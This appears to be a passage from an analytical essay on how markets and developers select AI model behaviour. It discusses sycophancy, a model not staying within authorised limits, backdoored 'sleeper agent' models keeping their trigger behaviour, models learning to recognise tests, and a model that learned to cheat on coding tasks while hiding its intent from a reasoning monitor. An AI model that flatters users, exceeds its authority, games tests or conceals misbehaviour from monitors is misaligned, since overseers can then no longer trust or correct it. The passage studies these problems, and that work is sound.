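If A has 20 known failures, B has 10 and g is 0.001, then A loses 2% and B loses 1% when no blame spreads. If τ is 0.8, A loses 2.8% and B loses 2.6%. The market shrinks more, but B's advantage falls from one percentage point to 0.2. If τ is 1, both lose 3%, and B has no advantage from being safer.

B's developer now also suffers for failures it can't prevent, so it has a stronger reason to want rules that would make A safer. The experiments measured judgments about public services, not purchases, so we can't use them to set τ for the AI market. A firm that tests several models itself might blame the right one more often than a member of the public would.

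### Developers as selectors

Developers can act on evidence without waiting for buyers to leave. For example, on 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that made the model flattering and more willing to endorse doubtful ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later, after users complained and its own staff saw that the behaviour was unacceptable.

OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed its checks. Among other changes, the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy under control. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for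 sycophancy and gave more weight to the favourable results.

Users' everyday preferences had therefore helped to produce the behaviour, and the developer deliberately removed it. The users who complained may have differed from those who rated individual answers. Flattery can be pleasant in a single answer but look like a serious fault when many people compare what the model has told them.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned for October, according to a Reuters report citing The Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up potential sales before any customer had experienced the failure. The company was already under scrutiny for the attack on Hugging Face, so outside pressure may have influenced the decision. This single case also does not show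 how often developers will accept a commercial loss over a less obvious problem.

Retraining can have a much larger effect than buyers switching between lines. In the Price equation example, a year of buyers leaving the worse of two equally sized lines reduced the average failure probability in the market only from 0.5% to 0.4995%. If the developer halved the worse line's failure probability in the next version, the average would fall to 0.25% with no change in market share, a reduction 500 times as large. But the developer would need to know about the failure and have a reason to fix it.

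### Whether a correction lasts

A correction may fix only the reported case. If a developer trains a bookkeeping model on examples of managers paying themselves through false suppliers, the model might learn to report false suppliers but still hide fictitious employees. It might also learn to recognise the developer's test. In either case, the model would pass the original test and appear to be fixed.

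Intel's engineers could locate the fault in the chip, which made their task easier than that of AI developers, who rarely know the cause of a behaviour so precisely. As *Intel's $475 million error* explains, the division table had 16 missing entries, of which only five caused errors. Intel restored those five and also filled all the unused entries in the relevant part of the table, so that the chip could no longer go wrong by reading an empty one.

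*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) shows how a correction can leave the cause of bad behaviour in place. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to behave badly only when a particular phrase or date appeared in the prompt. They then found other prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained the models not to misbehave on them. One model almost stopped misbehaving on those prompts, but still misbehaved nearly every time the original trigger appeared. The training had apparently taught it to recognise the real trigger more precisely. The researchers had created this behaviour deliberately, and behaviour that arises naturally may be easier to remove.

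A correction can also disappear when developers train the model further. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that training on even harmless examples could make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. After they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a widely used set of ordinary instructions, its rate of harmful responses rose from about 6% to 32%.

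Suppose each new version has a 10% chance of losing a particular correction, and nobody checks for the loss. The correction then has a 48% chance of surviving seven versions. If versions last 174 days, as in the earlier example, a decade includes about 21 of them, and the chance falls to 11%. A developer can avoid most of this loss by staging the theft again before every release and varying the details so that the model can't pass by recognising one case.

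OpenAI's later work on sycophancy shows that an improvement can carry over to another version. The company reported in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the most recent GPT-4o model. To achieve this, OpenAI trained GPT-5 specifically to be less sycophantic, in addition to withdrawing the April update. But some users objected when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers within days. Those customers preferred it for various reasons, including its warmth, so demand for an older version can keep an unwanted behaviour in use after the developer has reduced it in the next one.

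### Selection for failures that are harder to see

If developers correct only the failures they notice, the failures that remain will tend to be the ones they can't see. Suppose a model has 100 kinds of failure, half of them easy to see and half hard. Before each new version, its developer finds and removes 80% of the remaining easy ones and 5% of the remaining hard ones. After five versions the model has improved, but about 39 kinds of failure remain, practically all of them hard to see.

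The outcome is worse if some corrections teach the model to conceal a failure. If one correction in five does this and the rest succeed, about 49 hidden kinds of failure will remain after five versions, almost as many as at the start. The developer would have recorded all 50 obvious kinds as dealt with.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an experiment in which this kind of concealment occurred. The researchers trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and a second model checked its written reasoning for signs that it intended to cheat. When the researchers penalised the first model for such reasoning, it learned to cheat without revealing the intention, so the penalty reduced the evidence of cheating more than the cheating itself.

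Eicher examined a related problem at the level of whole populations of models. The "deceptive" beliefs in the simulation, which score well but do harm, need not involve any intention to mislead. In the simplest version, a belief's appeal to evaluators and its real value follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The share of beliefs that are deceptive at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π.

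The deceptive share before selection is 25% if appeal and value are unrelated and about 10% if their correlation is 0.8. Half of all beliefs appeal to evaluators, including every deceptive one. If selection removed the unappealing half, the deceptive share would double, to 50% or about 20%. The simulated selection was less complete but also raised the deceptive share. When appeal and value were unrelated, the share rose to the 35% mentioned earlier.

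A more elaborate version drew beliefs from three groups. Beliefs in the benign and deceptive groups appealed to evaluators equally on average, while those in the neutral group appealed much less. When 10% of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive group, deceptive beliefs made up about 32% of the final population. When 50% did, they made up about 55%. These figures exaggerate the increase, because a belief from another group also counted as deceptive if it combined appeal with harm. But selecting for higher scores could not separate the benign group from the deceptive one, because the evaluators had no way to prefer the benign group.

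Eicher then let beliefs change at random between generations, as they might when developers retrain a model. Under the strongest selection, the average test score rose from 0.70 to 0.96. But the models' average real value fell slightly as selection became stronger, from −0.058 to −0.083. The random changes gave selection more variation to act on, but it still acted on the test score.

Eicher also simulated several changes to the tests. Updating the questions to target common deceptive beliefs reduced the models' real value when done alone. Gradually improving the evaluators' ability to recognise harm reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Eicher calls this economically destructive, since a developer with better evaluators would have to accept models that score worse. Combining both changes with random variation in the beliefs reduced the deceptive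 share by 8.7 points and increased real value, while scores stayed about the same. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three were necessary.

The beliefs in the simulation are abstract numbers, and each model holds a fixed quantity of them. They act independently, whereas a real disposition might affect many kinds of behaviour. All the evaluators judge in the same way. Most importantly for rare failures, harm reduces a model's chance of leaving descendants only if evaluators detect it. The simulated market has no buyer who discovers a theft, no regulator who suspends a permit and no developer who shelves a release after an accident. Eicher proposes adding a severe penalty for sufficiently harmful beliefs, which would let researchers study how much such reactions counteract selection for a good score.
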